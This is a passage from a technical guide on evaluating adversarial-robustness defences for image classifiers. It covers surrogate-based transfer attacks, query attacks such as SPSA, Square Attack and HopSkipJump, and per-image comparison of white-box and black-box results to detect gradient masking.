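where $J_t(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each cleaned pixel with respect to each input pixel. An attack on the bare classifier leaves out this matrix and also evaluates the other factor at $x$ instead of $t(x)$. Suppose that two patterns compete for the same pixels. With the whole budget, the first raises the bare classifier's loss by 3 and the second by 1. The denoiser removes the first pattern completely and lets the second through. An attack on the bare classifier chooses the first pattern and achieves nothing, while an attack on the full system sees a slope of zero along the first and chooses the second.

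The denoiser had learned to remove perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers, and the surrogate produced perturbations of that kind. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sharing parameters is not enough. The attack may fail even against a model with no robustness unless someone has optimized the surrogate to produce examples that transfer to the defended model.

In the 2017 competition, the winning denoiser averaged 95.3% accuracy against the black-box attacks that other entrants submitted, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of them. An evaluator who used one of those stronger attacks would have reached the opposite conclusion about the denoiser. The budgets differ from the 2/255 above, so the figures are not directly comparable.

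In this case the gradients were fine and PGD found the adversarial examples, so the failed transfer attack did not affect the final verdict. If the denoiser had contained a step that blocks gradients, PGD would have failed too, and a model with no robustness would have passed the check.

PixelDefend is a defence that cleans each image by a long optimization, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through it. The strongest attack in its original evaluation was FGSM transferred from the undefended network, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75% at 8/255 in Uesato and colleagues' replication. A query attack reduced it to 10%. The transfer attack had therefore fooled the model on at most a quarter of the images, when at least 90% were vulnerable.

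The two main failures call for opposite remedies, since the surrogate without the defence was too different from the denoiser, while the surrogate with the defence had the same masking as the networks trained on single-step attacks. A network trained on the defended model's labels may avoid both problems if its training images include perturbed ones. With the denoiser, the surrogate would learn to ignore perturbations that don't change the labels, so an attack on it would have to find ones that do. Papernot and colleagues' shifted images already serve as perturbed training images to some extent, although nobody seems to have tried them on the denoiser.

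### Robust targets need robust surrogates

The undefended baseline has another weakness, which matters most for the best defences. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones by attacking ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, with a budget of 4/255. For single-surrogate attacks, both surrogates were WideResNet-101-2 networks, so the architecture stayed the same.

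It helps to check what such results measure before comparing them with others. Djilani and colleagues report a success rate, the share of images on which the attack changes the model's prediction. An image that the model already misclassified does not count as a success if its label stays the same. On Swin-L, the most robust transformer in the study, AutoAttack has a success rate of 26.0%, but robust accuracy is 59.6%, so the model misclassifies about 40% of images under attack. Most of the difference comes from images that the model got wrong before any attack. Li and colleagues instead report accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. They use only images that every tested model classified correctly beforehand, so subtracting this accuracy from 100% gives the success rate.

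In the table, the first number in each pair is for ordinary surrogates and the second is for robust ones. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, and GHOST randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections during the attack. BASES attacks an ensemble and adjusts each member's weight according to the defended model's responses, so it also uses queries.

| Defended model | AutoAttack (white-box) | MI-FGSM | GHOST | BASES |
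|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | – | 51.6% → 16.0% | 49.4% → 18.0% | 81.1% → 17.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.5% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 2.4% → 12.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 26.0% | 0.6% → 9.7% | 0.5% → 9.2% | 1.2% → 12.0% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 26.0% | 0.5% → 8.9% | 0.5% → 8.2% | 1.3% → 12.6% |
| Robust and ordinary model combined | 25.5% | 2.0% → 7.6% | 1.7% → 6.7% | 4.8% → 11.8% |

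Ordinary surrogates are nearly useless against the robust models. A success rate of 0.5% corresponds to about 25 of the 5,000 test images. Robust surrogates do roughly 5 to 18 times better against the three individual robust models, but much worse against the ordinary model.

Djilani and colleagues explain this in terms of blind spots. An attack on an ordinary network exploits its easiest weaknesses, which other ordinary networks share and adversarial training removes. A robust surrogate lacks those weaknesses, so the attack has to find others, which a robust target is more likely to share. The defence in the last row of the table, which mixes the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one, fits this account. Under AutoAttack it is about as robust as Swin-L, but attacks from ordinary surrogates fool it three to four times as often, presumably through the ordinary model.

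The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust models were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures. This measure is a poor way to choose a surrogate for a model suspected of masking, because it uses the defended model's own gradient, which may be zero or misleading.

Starting from a robust surrogate barely helped LGV, an attack that first trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions along the way. Its success rate against Swin-L rose only from 1.1% to 1.6%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the further training destroys the surrogate's robustness. This is plausible, because the same attack still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images, as an attack from an ordinary surrogate would. An evaluator should therefore measure a surrogate's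 robustness after any further training.

Suppose Swin-L masked its gradients and PGD succeeded on only 5% of images. MI-FGSM from the ordinary surrogate would succeed on 0.5%, which would raise no suspicion. From the robust surrogate it would succeed on 8.9%, more than PGD, and so expose the masking. If PGD had succeeded on 15%, however, none of the attacks in the table would have beaten it, although AutoAttack shows that at least 26% is possible. On a largely robust model, even a good transfer attack can only reveal severe masking.

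BASES had an advantage over the single-surrogate attacks because its robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model that the same group trained with the same defence as Swin-L. A surrogate with the same defence was useful here because the defence seems to produce real robustness instead of gradient masking.

### Crafting the perturbation

After choosing a surrogate, the evaluator has to decide how to attack it. The usual PGD settings are a poor default because they are meant for fooling the network that supplies the gradients, whereas a transfer attack needs adversarial examples that still work on a different network.

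The simplest improvement is to continue the attack after the surrogate first misclassifies the image. Carlini and colleagues recommend examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence, like the large-margin examples that fooled distilled networks. With a fixed budget, this means running every step and returning the image with the highest loss, so attack libraries that stop early to save time are unsuitable.

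Early researchers found that iterative attacks fooled the surrogate more often than single-step ones but the defended model less often. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred five attacks from other models to their ensemble-trained networks in 2017, the single-step FGSM was the strongest. Iterative attacks probably transferred less well because they follow small details of the surrogate's loss that the defended model may not share, and because they may use less of the budget. If an iterative attack raises a pixel in one step and lowers it in the next, the pixel ends up close to its original value, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$.

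A random start can also weaken a transfer attack. The random step that strengthened the white-box attack on the trained Inception v3 weakened transfer from Inception v4, reducing the error rate from 36.3% to 31.4%. That attack uses half its budget on the random step, and random noise has little effect on a network whose gradient the attacker isn't following. In most cases in Li and colleagues' benchmark, PGD also transferred slightly less well with a random start than without one. An evaluator should therefore use a random start only for the white-box attack.

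Later work made iterative attacks transfer well, mostly by keeping them from fitting the surrogate too closely. The first method was momentum. Instead of following the current gradient, the attack adds up the gradients from all steps so far:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(s(x^t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(s(x^t),y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g^{t+1})\big).$$

Here $s$ is the surrogate, and $\mu$, often 1, sets the weight given to past gradients. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm gives each step's gradient the same total size. Gradient components that keep the same sign across steps accumulate, while those that change sign tend to cancel.

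The second method, input diversity, changes the image before each gradient computation. The attack may resize and pad it at random, shift it by a few pixels, add noise or mix in another image. This favors perturbations that still work after such changes, which are more likely to work on another model as well.

Li and colleagues tested combinations of these methods with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, using each of ten undefended networks in turn as the surrogate and the others as targets. The best combination used momentum, random resizing, shifting, noise and the random removal of patches of the perturbation. It reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.4% (a 57.6% success rate). Plain iterative FGSM from a ResNet-50 reduced it only to 87.8%, but that figure comes from one surrogate instead of ten, so part of the difference may be due to the choice of surrogate.

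The type of momentum hardly mattered, with three variants leaving accuracy between 42.42% and 42.46%. More diversity usually strengthened the attack, but adding random rescaling of the pixel values to the best combination raised the remaining accuracy to 43.1%, and also mixing in other images raised it to 44.1%.

Running an attack for more steps also no longer generally reduces its success rate. In Djilani and colleagues' tests with a perturbation budget of 16/255, five times as many steps raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 88.8% to 93.8% on an ordinary ResNet-50, and from 10.5% to 12.7% on an adversarially trained one. The change on Swin-L was negligible.

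Against robust models, the choice of surrogate matters far more than the crafting method. The seven single-surrogate attacks in *RobustBlack* that use momentum, input diversity or altered skip connections had success rates between 6.8% and 9.0% on Swin-L with the robust surrogate. Switching from the ordinary to the robust surrogate multiplied each attack's success rate by 5 to 18. An evaluator with limited time should find or train another surrogate before trying another attack method.

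Preprocessing is a smaller source of error. Many classifiers resize and crop images before classifying them, which shifts or removes part of the perturbation. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-50 surrogate, including each target's normal preprocessing raised average accuracy under attack from 86.2% to 87.8%. An evaluator knows these steps, though a real attacker may not, and can apply them to the surrogate during the attack.

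### A minimum set and a positive control

Given these results, three surrogates seem to be a reasonable minimum. Each covers a failure that the others may share:

1. **An undefended network with a different architecture**, trained on the same data. It cannot inherit masking from the defence or from the defended model's architecture.
2. **A PGD-trained network**, preferably trained with a budget close to the one in the test. It is the only one of the three with much chance against a model that is partly robust.
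3. **An ordinary network trained on the defended model's labels**, for both original and perturbed images. It can pick up what the defence does to perturbations without copying its gradients.

If the defence is an added component, the undefended baseline is already available as a fourth surrogate. The evaluator attacks each surrogate separately, using momentum, input diversity and no random start, and then attacks the full ensemble. All of these attacks need the same budget as the white-box attack. The choice of this set is a judgement based on the experiments above, and no benchmark has tested the set as a whole.

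Before using a surrogate to attack the defended model, the evaluator should show that its perturbations can fool a weak model. This is a positive control, like a laboratory test on a sample known to give a positive result. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for new attack algorithms, using models that are known to be broken or deliberately built to be insecure. If a transfer attack cannot fool a weak model, its failure on the defended model is not evidence of robustness, and the cause may be as trivial as the surrogate and the target expecting different pixel ranges.

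The right weak model depends on the surrogate. For the two ordinary surrogates, an undefended network trained from a different random seed works, as long as it isn't one of the surrogates. At 4/255 on ImageNet, most attacks in *RobustBlack* succeed 40% to 90% of the time. The PGD-trained surrogate would look poor in this test, since robust surrogates mostly reached only 8% to 18% on the ordinary ResNet-50. A fairer control for it is a weakly robust model, such as the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table. Against that model, 12% is a good success rate, and an ordinary surrogate reaches 1%.

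A second control checks whether the whole comparison can detect masking. The evaluator takes a PGD-trained network that is not among the surrogates and multiplies its logits by 1,000. The adversarial examples stay the same, but the large logits make the gradient vanish, as they do in distilled models. A gap of 0.2 between the top two logits becomes 200, enough to stall PGD on the usual loss in 32-bit arithmetic.

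On this deliberately masked model, the transfer attacks should clearly beat PGD. If they don't, the surrogates are too weak to reveal even complete masking on a robust model, and their failure on the real defence is only weak evidence that its gradients aren't masked. If the transfer attacks do beat PGD, the evaluator can restore the gradients by undoing the multiplication, run PGD again and measure what share of its adversarial examples the transfer attacks had also found. That share gives a rough idea of how much masking they could miss on a similar model.

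## Running attacks that only query the model

A transfer attack can fail because the surrogate and the defended model have different weaknesses. Query attacks avoid this problem by testing each change on the defended model itself, including any denoiser or other added component. They need neither a surrogate nor training data, but they often take thousands of queries per image and can use only the model's outputs. SPSA uses the model's scores to estimate a gradient, Square Attack uses them to decide which random changes to keep, and Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the predicted label. These attacks fail against different defences, so an evaluator should normally run more than one.

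SPSA and Square Attack both try to lower the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes:

$$J(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x).$$

The model misclassifies the image when the margin is negative. An outside attacker may see only probabilities, but an evaluator can compute the margin from the logits.

### SPSA

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from scores is to change one pixel value at a time, which takes 6,144 queries for a single estimate on a CIFAR-10 image if each value needs two. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the values at once. At each step it draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, queries the model on both sides of the current image, and computes

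$$g_i=\frac{J(x^t+\delta v_i)-J(x^t-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i,\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the length of the probe, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the same projection as in PGD.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the margin is $0.2-3a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the pixels. The attacker doesn't know this formula and uses probes of $\delta=0.01$:

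- For $v=(1,1)$, the two queries return margins of 0.18 and 0.22. The difference divided by 0.02 is −2, so $g=(-2,-2)$.
- For $v=(1,-1)$, they return 0.16 and 0.24. The quotient is −4, so $g=(-4,4)$.

The average equals the gradient, $(-3,1)$. A step with $\alpha=0.025$ changes the pixels by $(0.075,-0.025)$ and lowers the margin to −0.05, so the model now misclassifies the image.

The first pair alone would have moved the second pixel the wrong way, because the first pixel's effect outweighed the second's. This noise grows with the number of pixels. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had slopes of equal size, the noise in each value's estimate from one pair would be about 55 times the slope itself. Averaging 256 pairs reduces the noise to about 3.5 times the slope. SPSA therefore needs many steps to make steady progress, and 100 steps with 256 pairs each take 51,200 queries.

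SPSA never differentiates the model, so it can attack components whose gradients are missing or useless. Uesato and colleagues used it for both of the query attacks mentioned earlier, on JPEG compression and PixelDefend.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% (PGD, transferred) | 0% |
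| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% (FGSM, transferred) | 10% |

JPEG compression involves rounding, which blocks the gradient, but a finite probe can still push some values across a rounding threshold and change the score. PixelDefend's vanishing gradient doesn't stop SPSA either, because SPSA uses only the final scores.

Standard gradient attacks could not run through the JPEG step and were impractical on PixelDefend, so these results don't show SPSA beating a working gradient attack. The 10% may be too high. Every query to PixelDefend runs the whole cleaning procedure, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a search that uses more computation might find further adversarial examples.

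SPSA can't move the image if the scores it compares are identical, as when a saturated softmax returns exactly 1 for the correct class at both ends of every probe. Rounding has a similar effect, since a service that reports probabilities to two decimal places will usually hide a change of 0.002. Reading the logits solves both problems if they arise only at the output, but not if an earlier layer saturates. SPSA also has several settings to tune, and a badly chosen probe length can make it fail even on a model with no robustness.

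### Square Attack

Square Attack does not estimate a slope at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full budget $\epsilon$ at random.
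2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the previous image.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model errs or the queries run out.

The main setting is the share of the image that each initial square covers. With a share of 5%, the squares on a 224 by 224 image start 50 pixels wide and end 3 pixels wide, because the schedule halves their area eight times over 10,000 queries.

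The shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters, and a square patch of constant colour covers as many complete filters as possible. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, the full attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that changed the same number of randomly scattered values, each with its own sign.

This design gets past sharp bends near the image because the attack almost never tests points there. In the earlier one-pixel example, where a shift of $t$ changed the loss by $t-t^3$, FGSM went to $t=2$ and PGD could stop near 0.58. Square Attack tries only $t=2$ and $t=-2$, so it soon finds the highest loss. However, it would miss errors that the model makes only at intermediate values.

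Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a known case of gradient masking, the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. PGD is ineffective against this model when the perturbation budget is in the $\ell_2$ norm. For this norm, Square Attack moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack. The last four attacks are score-based and had 10,000 queries per image.

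| Attack | $\ell_2$ budget 2.0 | $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | $\ell_2$ budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.0, PGD with 100 starts missed adversarial examples on at least 43.1% of the images. An evaluator who had run only SignHunter for comparison would have seen the white-box attack do much better and found nothing suspicious. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which works well in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but poorly in $\ell_2$. A query attack therefore has to suit the norm as well as the defence.

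On two other masked MNIST models, a single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 6.1% and 2.6%. PGD reduced it to 62.4% and 70.6% with one start, and needed 10,000 starts to reach 4.1% and 5.0%.

Gradient masking can affect the Square Attack if the model's scores are saturated, although Andriushchenko and colleagues write that it does not. When every proposal returns the same margin, the attack rejects them all and stays at the initial stripes. It can then succeed only if the stripes, alone or with one square added, change the label.

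### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label, so saturated scores don't affect them. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may be heavily distorted, and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is a random walk that starts from random noise the model assigns to a wrong class. Each step first moves in a random direction at a constant distance from the original image, then moves slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the label is still wrong. When far fewer than half of the random moves keep the wrong label, the attack shortens them, because the boundary between the two labels is then too curved for moves of that length. The attack has converged once the steps towards the original shrink to zero.

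Each query shows only whether the label changed, so the attack needs many queries. On a ResNet-50 it took about 1.2 million per image to converge, although it reached nearly imperceptible perturbations much sooner. Ten runs on one image ended in two different places at similar distances from the original.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to learn more from the same labels. Boundary Attack throws away proposals that restore the correct label, whereas HopSkipJump uses them to work out which way the boundary faces. One round has three parts:

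1. A binary search between the misclassified image and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attack queries $B$ small random steps $\delta u_b$ from that point. It sets $\phi$ to +1 where the label is wrong and −1 where it is correct, and averages
$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$
3. It moves in the resulting direction, deeper into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next binary search then starts from there.

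In two dimensions, suppose the attack tries steps to the right, up, left and down, and only the first two keep the wrong label. The average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which points up and to the right, into the misclassified region. The real attack also subtracts the mean of $\phi$ to reduce noise.

With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump brought around 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original image. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. Chen and colleagues also found that Boundary Attack does not work for minimizing the $\ell_\infty$ distance, so HopSkipJump is the better choice for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget, so comparing them with PGD requires counting the images whose perturbation fits PGD's budget, measured in the same norm.

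Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels can get past vanishing gradients, saturated or rounded scores, and components without a derivative. Boundary Attack had already succeeded against distilled networks before HopSkipJump. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of images using 1,000 queries and on 99% using 50,000.

These attacks are most vulnerable at the decision boundary. According to Chen and colleagues, a defender could limit queries near the boundary, or widen it by adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs. Noise near the boundary also disrupts the binary search.

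### Randomness

Randomized models interfere with all of these attacks. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called randomized models the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks fail.

SPSA amplifies noise because it divides a small difference in margins by a small probe length. In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each margin would add an error of about 3.5 to each slope estimate, although the true slopes are −3 and 1. Square Attack compares each proposal with the best margin so far, so a single margin that noise makes too low can cause it to reject real improvements afterwards. HopSkipJump may misplace the boundary. It became unstable on a defence that classifies random points around the input and takes a majority vote, until Chen and colleagues made its binary search coarser. It then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images with 2,000 queries.

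An outside attacker can average the model's answers to repeated queries, but 100 repetitions per point reduce the noise only tenfold. An evaluator can do better by fixing the model's random choices and attacking that version, a check that Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the attack fails even without randomness, the attack probably has another fault. If it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and average over it. Only images that also fool the model under fresh random choices count against the real defence.

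### Defences aimed at query attacks

Some recent defences are designed to stop query attacks rather than remove adversarial examples. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random positive number, which leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes successive scores hard to compare. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) targets score-based attackers who adapt to the defence.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use no randomness. Their defence leaves the classifier alone and alters the probabilities it returns. Let $f$ be the gap between the two largest probabilities, and $\tilde f$ the same gap in the altered output. The defence looks for an output $\tilde y$ that solves

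$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle\nabla_x f(x),\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1\le\xi,$$

where $\hat y$ is the original output and $\xi$, set to 0.5, limits the total change. A small or negative product means that the slope visible to an attacker points away from the true one. If the altered output has a different top class, the defence swaps the two values back, so the label never changes. Averaging doesn't help the attacker, because repeating a query returns the same misleading answer.

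On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, this defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%. Random logit scaling reduced it to 47.31%. But the defended model gives every image the same label as the undefended one, so every adversarial example for one also fools the other. Adversarial examples therefore still exist for at least 99.38% of the images, and Square Attack missed them on at least 68.67% of the images when run against the first defense.

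This makes a comparison with PGD nearly useless. Suppose a model with masked gradients had such a wrapper, and PGD fooled it on 40% of images. Square Attack's 31% would look normal, because a black-box attack is expected to be weaker than a white-box one, but both attacks would have missed most of the adversarial examples.

The evaluator can remedy this by running the score-based attack on the classifier's original logits, since the wrapper doesn't affect which images are adversarial. Another option is HopSkipJump, which would receive the same labels with and without the wrapper. Javeri and colleagues tested only score-based attacks.

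Score-based attacks may also do better than these results suggest. Along Square Attack's path on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the visible slope and the true slope stayed around 25° to 28°. A small enough step still leads downhill if the angle is under 90°, so more queries could help, and 1,000 is a tenth of Square Attack's usual limit. The paper's two adaptive attacks are not a demanding test either. On an ImageNet vision transformer, they succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, while ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.83%. The defence can still be useful for its stated purpose, which is to protect against an outsider with a limited number of queries.

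### Which attack to run first

Square Attack, a random search method, is the best first choice for most evaluations with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. It has one main setting, searches directly within the budget and compares points far enough apart to get past local bends in the loss surface. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* and also found that random search gives the strongest results under fixed $\ell_\infty$ budgets, while methods that estimate gradients are better at finding the smallest perturbation.

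HopSkipJump should come second, to cover failures caused by the scores. It should come first if the defence alters, rounds or hides its scores and the evaluator can't access the original ones. Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a first step for any new defence, and Carlini and colleagues advise running at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels. SPSA is worth adding when a component blocks the gradient and Square Attack makes little progress, but it takes more tuning.

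### Queries, restarts and sample size

The number of queries should depend on when the attack stops improving, not on what a real attacker could afford. A limit of 1,000 is reasonable for studying an online service, but too low for detecting gradient masking. Published settings give a starting point:

| Attack | Queries per image | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 10,000 on ImageNet, 20,000 on defended models | One run, or 50 restarts on the most robust MNIST models |
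| HopSkipJump | 25,000 on ordinary models, 50,000 on defended ones | 100 random steps in the first round, more in later rounds |
| Boundary Attack | About 1.2 million to converge on ImageNet | Step lengths adjust automatically |

These numbers can be too low. Query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000.

Restarts help when a random search gets stuck. With 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, Square Attack reduced the PGD-trained MNIST model's accuracy to 88.25% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack known at the time. Carlini and colleagues report that ten random starts have been effective for iterative attacks, which is a more practical default.

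Most of these experiments used 1,000 test images, which limits the standard error of an error rate to at most 1.6 percentage points. With 100 images, which Chen and colleagues used on ImageNet, the standard error can reach 5 points, enough to hide a moderate reversal. When computation is limited, running a full search on a few hundred images is more useful than stopping the search early on thousands.

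To check whether an attack has converged, the evaluator doubles the number of queries and sees whether the success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues recommend this test for attack iterations generally. If Square Attack fools the model on 31% of images with 10,000 queries and 38% with 20,000, it has not converged, and the evaluator should double the queries again. Each run has to start from scratch because Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the total number of queries, so continuing an old run would only add more of the smallest squares.

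If the success rate stays level after the query budget is doubled, the attack has stopped finding adversarial examples, but some may still exist. On a model with completely saturated scores, Square Attack's success rate may stay near zero from the start. Running HopSkipJump on the same images is a simple way to tell whether the model is robust or its scores are uninformative.

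## Comparing the results image by image

After running a white-box and a black-box attack, an evaluator has two results for every image. Most papers reduce these to two error rates, which don't show how many images only the black-box attack succeeded on. Each of these images has an adversarial example that the white-box attack missed, and there can be many such images even if the white-box attack is stronger on average.

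### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both attacks must use the same images, norm, perturbation budget, success criterion and treatment of randomness, and the white-box attack must have converged. Otherwise, the black-box attack can look stronger even on a model without gradient masking.

Query attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on fewer images. Suppose PGD runs on one random set of 200 images and a query attack on another, both error rates are near 50%, and the query attack is really three percentage points weaker. The query attack will still show the higher error rate about 27% of the time. This may have happened in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, where a PGD-trained model kept 38% accuracy under PGD and 36% under SPSA. The PGD figures in that paper are multiples of half a point and the SPSA figures are whole points, which suggests 200 images for PGD and 100 for SPSA.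 Chance could easily produce a two-point gap with samples of that size.

The two attacks are comparable only if they use the same norm and budget. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, whereas a common $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5. A query attack with the first budget can therefore easily beat PGD with the second. A mismatch in pixel scale can cause the same error and is harder to notice. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan et al., 2020) rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, so a change of eight intensity levels becomes 16/255. If an evaluator entered the usual 8/255 for PGD on such a model, PGD could change each value by only four levels, while a query attack on the original images could change it by eight.

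Both attacks should be scored by the same success criterion. Suppose a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 images before any attack. PGD causes mistakes on 400 of the other 850 and a transfer attack on 350, so the error rates are 55% and 50%. But PGD's success rate on the 850 images the model first labelled correctly is only 47%, and comparing that with the transfer attack's 50% error rate would make PGD look weaker. Papers also differ in what counts as a mistake. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) counts ordinary misclassifications in most experiments, but in some it requires the correct class to fall out of the model's top three. The models tested generally resisted these confident mistakes better, so a white-box attack held to the stricter rule would look too weak beside a black-box attack held to the ordinary one.

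If a model is randomized, a query attack that stops at the first wrong label has many chances to succeed by luck. For example, if the model's internal noise produces a wrong label for some unaltered image 1% of the time, 500 queries will produce at least one wrong label with a probability of 99.3%. PGD gets only one chance if the evaluator classifies its final image once. The evaluator can correct for this by saving the final image from each attack and classifying it several times with fresh noise. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, classify each attacked image five times and, for each original image, count the attack that does best on average.

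**Convergence.** Suppose ten steps of PGD break 40% of images, a transfer attack breaks 43%, and 100 steps of PGD break 52%. The ten-step result overstated the model's robustness because the attack stopped too early, not because of gradient masking.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that all of these conditions hold and that an evaluator attacks 1,000 images, with the following results:

| | Black-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack fails | Total |
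|---|---|---|---|
| **White-box attack succeeds** | 390 | 110 | 500 |
| **White-box attack fails** | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| **Total** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The black-box attack breaks 60 images that survived the white-box attack. This doesn't show in the averages, where the white-box attack breaks 50% of images and the black-box attack 45%. Together the attacks break 560 of the 1,000 images, so the combined error rate is 56% and the robust accuracy is at most 44%, not 50%. Subtracting the two averages gave a lower bound of −5 points on the model's obscurity to the white-box attack, which is useless because obscurity can't be negative. Counting the 60 images in the table instead raises the bound to 6 points.

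The averages alone say very little about the number of black-box-only successes. If the white-box error rate is $w$ and the black-box error rate is $b$, the share $s$ of black-box-only successes can be anything in the range

$$\max(0,\,b-w)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(b,\,1-w).$$

With $w=0.50$ and $b=0.45$, the share of images that only the black-box attack fools can be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The same two averages therefore fit both a model on which the black-box attack found nothing new and one on which at least 95% of the images are vulnerable. A large share is plausible because masking can affect some images more than others, as it did on the networks trained on single-step attacks. A white-box attack can fail on the masked images and still have the higher average success rate if it does very well on the unmasked ones.

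Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst case separately for each image:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;f(a(x)).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of test images, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks, and $a(x)$ the image that attack $a$ makes from $x$. The function $f$ is 1 if the model labels $a(x)$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so the minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds. In the example the formula gives 0.44. Reporting only the strongest attack means averaging over the images first and then taking the minimum over the attacks, which gives 0.50 here and can never give a lower figure than the formula. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the per-image worst case, so a wide gap between the two is unusual and worth investigating.

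Only images that survived the white-box attack can become black-box-only successes, so an evaluator with limited compute can focus the query attack on those 500. A few dozen of the other images are worth including as a control, because if the query attack can't break images that PGD breaks easily, its failure on the survivors is weak evidence against gradient masking.

### What needs statistics

The evaluator doesn't need a significance test when only the black-box attack succeeds on an image. If the altered image is within the perturbation budget and the model mislabels it again when rechecked, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example for that image. One such image shows that the reported robust accuracy on the test set is too high, though in a set of 1,000 images the error is only 0.1 percentage points.

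Statistics matter for a claim about inputs outside the test set. For a share $\hat s$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat s\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}}.$$

For 60 black-box-only successes in 1,000 images, the interval is about 4.5% to 7.5%. For the combined error rate of 56%, it is about 53% to 59%. The approximation fails for very small counts, where an exact binomial interval is better. If there are no black-box-only successes in 1,000 images, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3% with 100 images.

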